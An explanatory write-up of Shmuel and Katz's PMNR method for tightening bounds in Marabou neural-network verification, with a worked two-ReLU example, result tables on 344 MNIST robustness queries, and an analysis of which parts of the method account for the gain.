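The number of constraints in step 3 limits the size of the group. Each neuron can enter with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all, and at least two must take part. A group of d neurons therefore has 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method uses each combination once with the upper lines and once with the lower lines.

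### From −0.15 to 0.1

In Shmuel and Katz's small example, the output is 26.1 − y1 − 3·y2, where y1 and y2 are ReLUs with pre-activations p1 and p2. DeepPoly's bounds for it, [−0.15, 40.1], just fail to rule out a negative output. The lower bound occurs at p1 = 5 and p2 = 7, where the upper lines allow y1 = 5.25 and y2 = 7.

One of PMNR's eight joint constraints is

y1 + y2 ≤ 7/8·p1 + 7/12·p2 + 3.54.

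Summing DeepPoly's two separate upper lines gives the same expression with 3.79 in place of 3.54. At p1 = 5 and p2 = 7, the joint constraint limits the sum to 12 instead of 12.25. This raises the lowest possible output by 0.25, to 0.1, so the query is UNSAT.

The new output range is [0.1, 26.1]. The drop in the upper bound from 40.1 doesn't require joint constraints. The outputs of the two ReLUs can't be negative, so plain interval arithmetic also gives 26.1. The lower bound is still far from the true minimum, 12.1. Most of that gap comes from an earlier layer of absolute-value neurons, where the relaxation combines values that never occur together for the same input.

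### Results on 344 queries

Shmuel and Katz tested PMNR on six fully connected MNIST classifiers with between 280 and 800 hidden neurons. Each query tests whether the outputs stay close to their original values when each pixel changes by up to a fixed amount between 0.02 and 0.08. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, just under four hours, on a machine with two cores and 4 GB of memory. The average times in the table cover only the queries that each version solved.

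| Activations | Queries | Solved, DeepPoly | Solved, PMNR | Average time, DeepPoly | Average time, PMNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 129 s | 67 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 501 s | 294 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 16 s | 1,321 s |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 6,742 s | 6,138 s |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 46 s | 54 s |
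| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 27 | 19 s | 22 s |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 751 s | 619 s |

The number of solved queries rose by 49%, from 202 to 301. On the first four networks, whose activations are all piecewise linear, it rose from 174 to 245. (The paper's text also gives 156 for DeepPoly on these networks, but only 174 fits the overall total of 202.)

Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from the eight-layer leaky ReLU network and none came from the network with sign and maximum functions.

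The average time fell by 17%, but that figure is not a reliable measure of speed. The two averages cover different sets of queries, and PMNR's includes harder queries that DeepPoly never finished. The network with sign and maximum functions also dominates both averages. Without it, the average would be 164 seconds for DeepPoly and 268 seconds for PMNR.

PMNR helps when the search would otherwise be long, but on easy queries it often made Marabou slower. On every network except the one with sigmoids, Shmuel and Katz found several dozen queries that Marabou solved quickly with either PMNR or DeepPoly, but faster with DeepPoly. On these queries, PMNR's extra analysis took more time than it saved in the search.

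### Which part of the method helped

Shmuel and Katz also ran several variants, which give a better idea of where the improvement came from.

| First analysis | Queries solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Forward-backward analysis | 194 | 168 s |
| PMNR, randomly chosen neurons | 273 | 261 s |
| PMNR, one round | 298 | 451 s |
| PMNR, up to ten rounds | 301 | 619 s |
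| Joint constraints for nearly all unfixed neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Forward-backward analysis solves linear programs in both directions, as PMNR does in its last step, but without joint constraints. It solved slightly fewer queries than DeepPoly, so solving linear programs was not enough to produce PMNR's gain. The gain most likely comes from the joint constraints, although PMNR also tunes the slopes of its single-neuron lines.

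Most of the gain came from the first round. The other nine added only three solved queries.

PMNR solved 71 more queries than DeepPoly even when it chose neurons at random, and random choice did as well as the scoring rule on all four networks that use leaky ReLUs. The scoring rule helped most clearly on the network with products and softmax, where PMNR solved 29 queries with the rule and 10 with random choice.

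It also solved 18 queries on the network with sign and maximum functions, where the random version solved 9, but this difference may depend on the time limit. DeepPoly solved 18 queries there too, although its bounds can't be tighter than those of either PMNR version. If nine of DeepPoly's 18 were the quick ones the random version also solved, the other nine must have taken about 13,500 seconds each. A little extra computation in the random version could have pushed those nine past the 14,100-second limit.

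Adding joint constraints for nearly all unfixed neurons was usually too slow. This version solved 40 of the 272 queries on the piecewise-linear networks, all 40 on the leaky ReLU network with five layers. When Marabou had enough time to compute them, the tighter bounds did help on the network with products and softmax, where this version solved all 36 queries, seven more than PMNR, at an average of 6,485 seconds each.

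None of the six networks uses only ordinary ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0, so the gain might differ in size on networks like ACAS Xu. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with β-CROWN and tests on data other than MNIST to future work.
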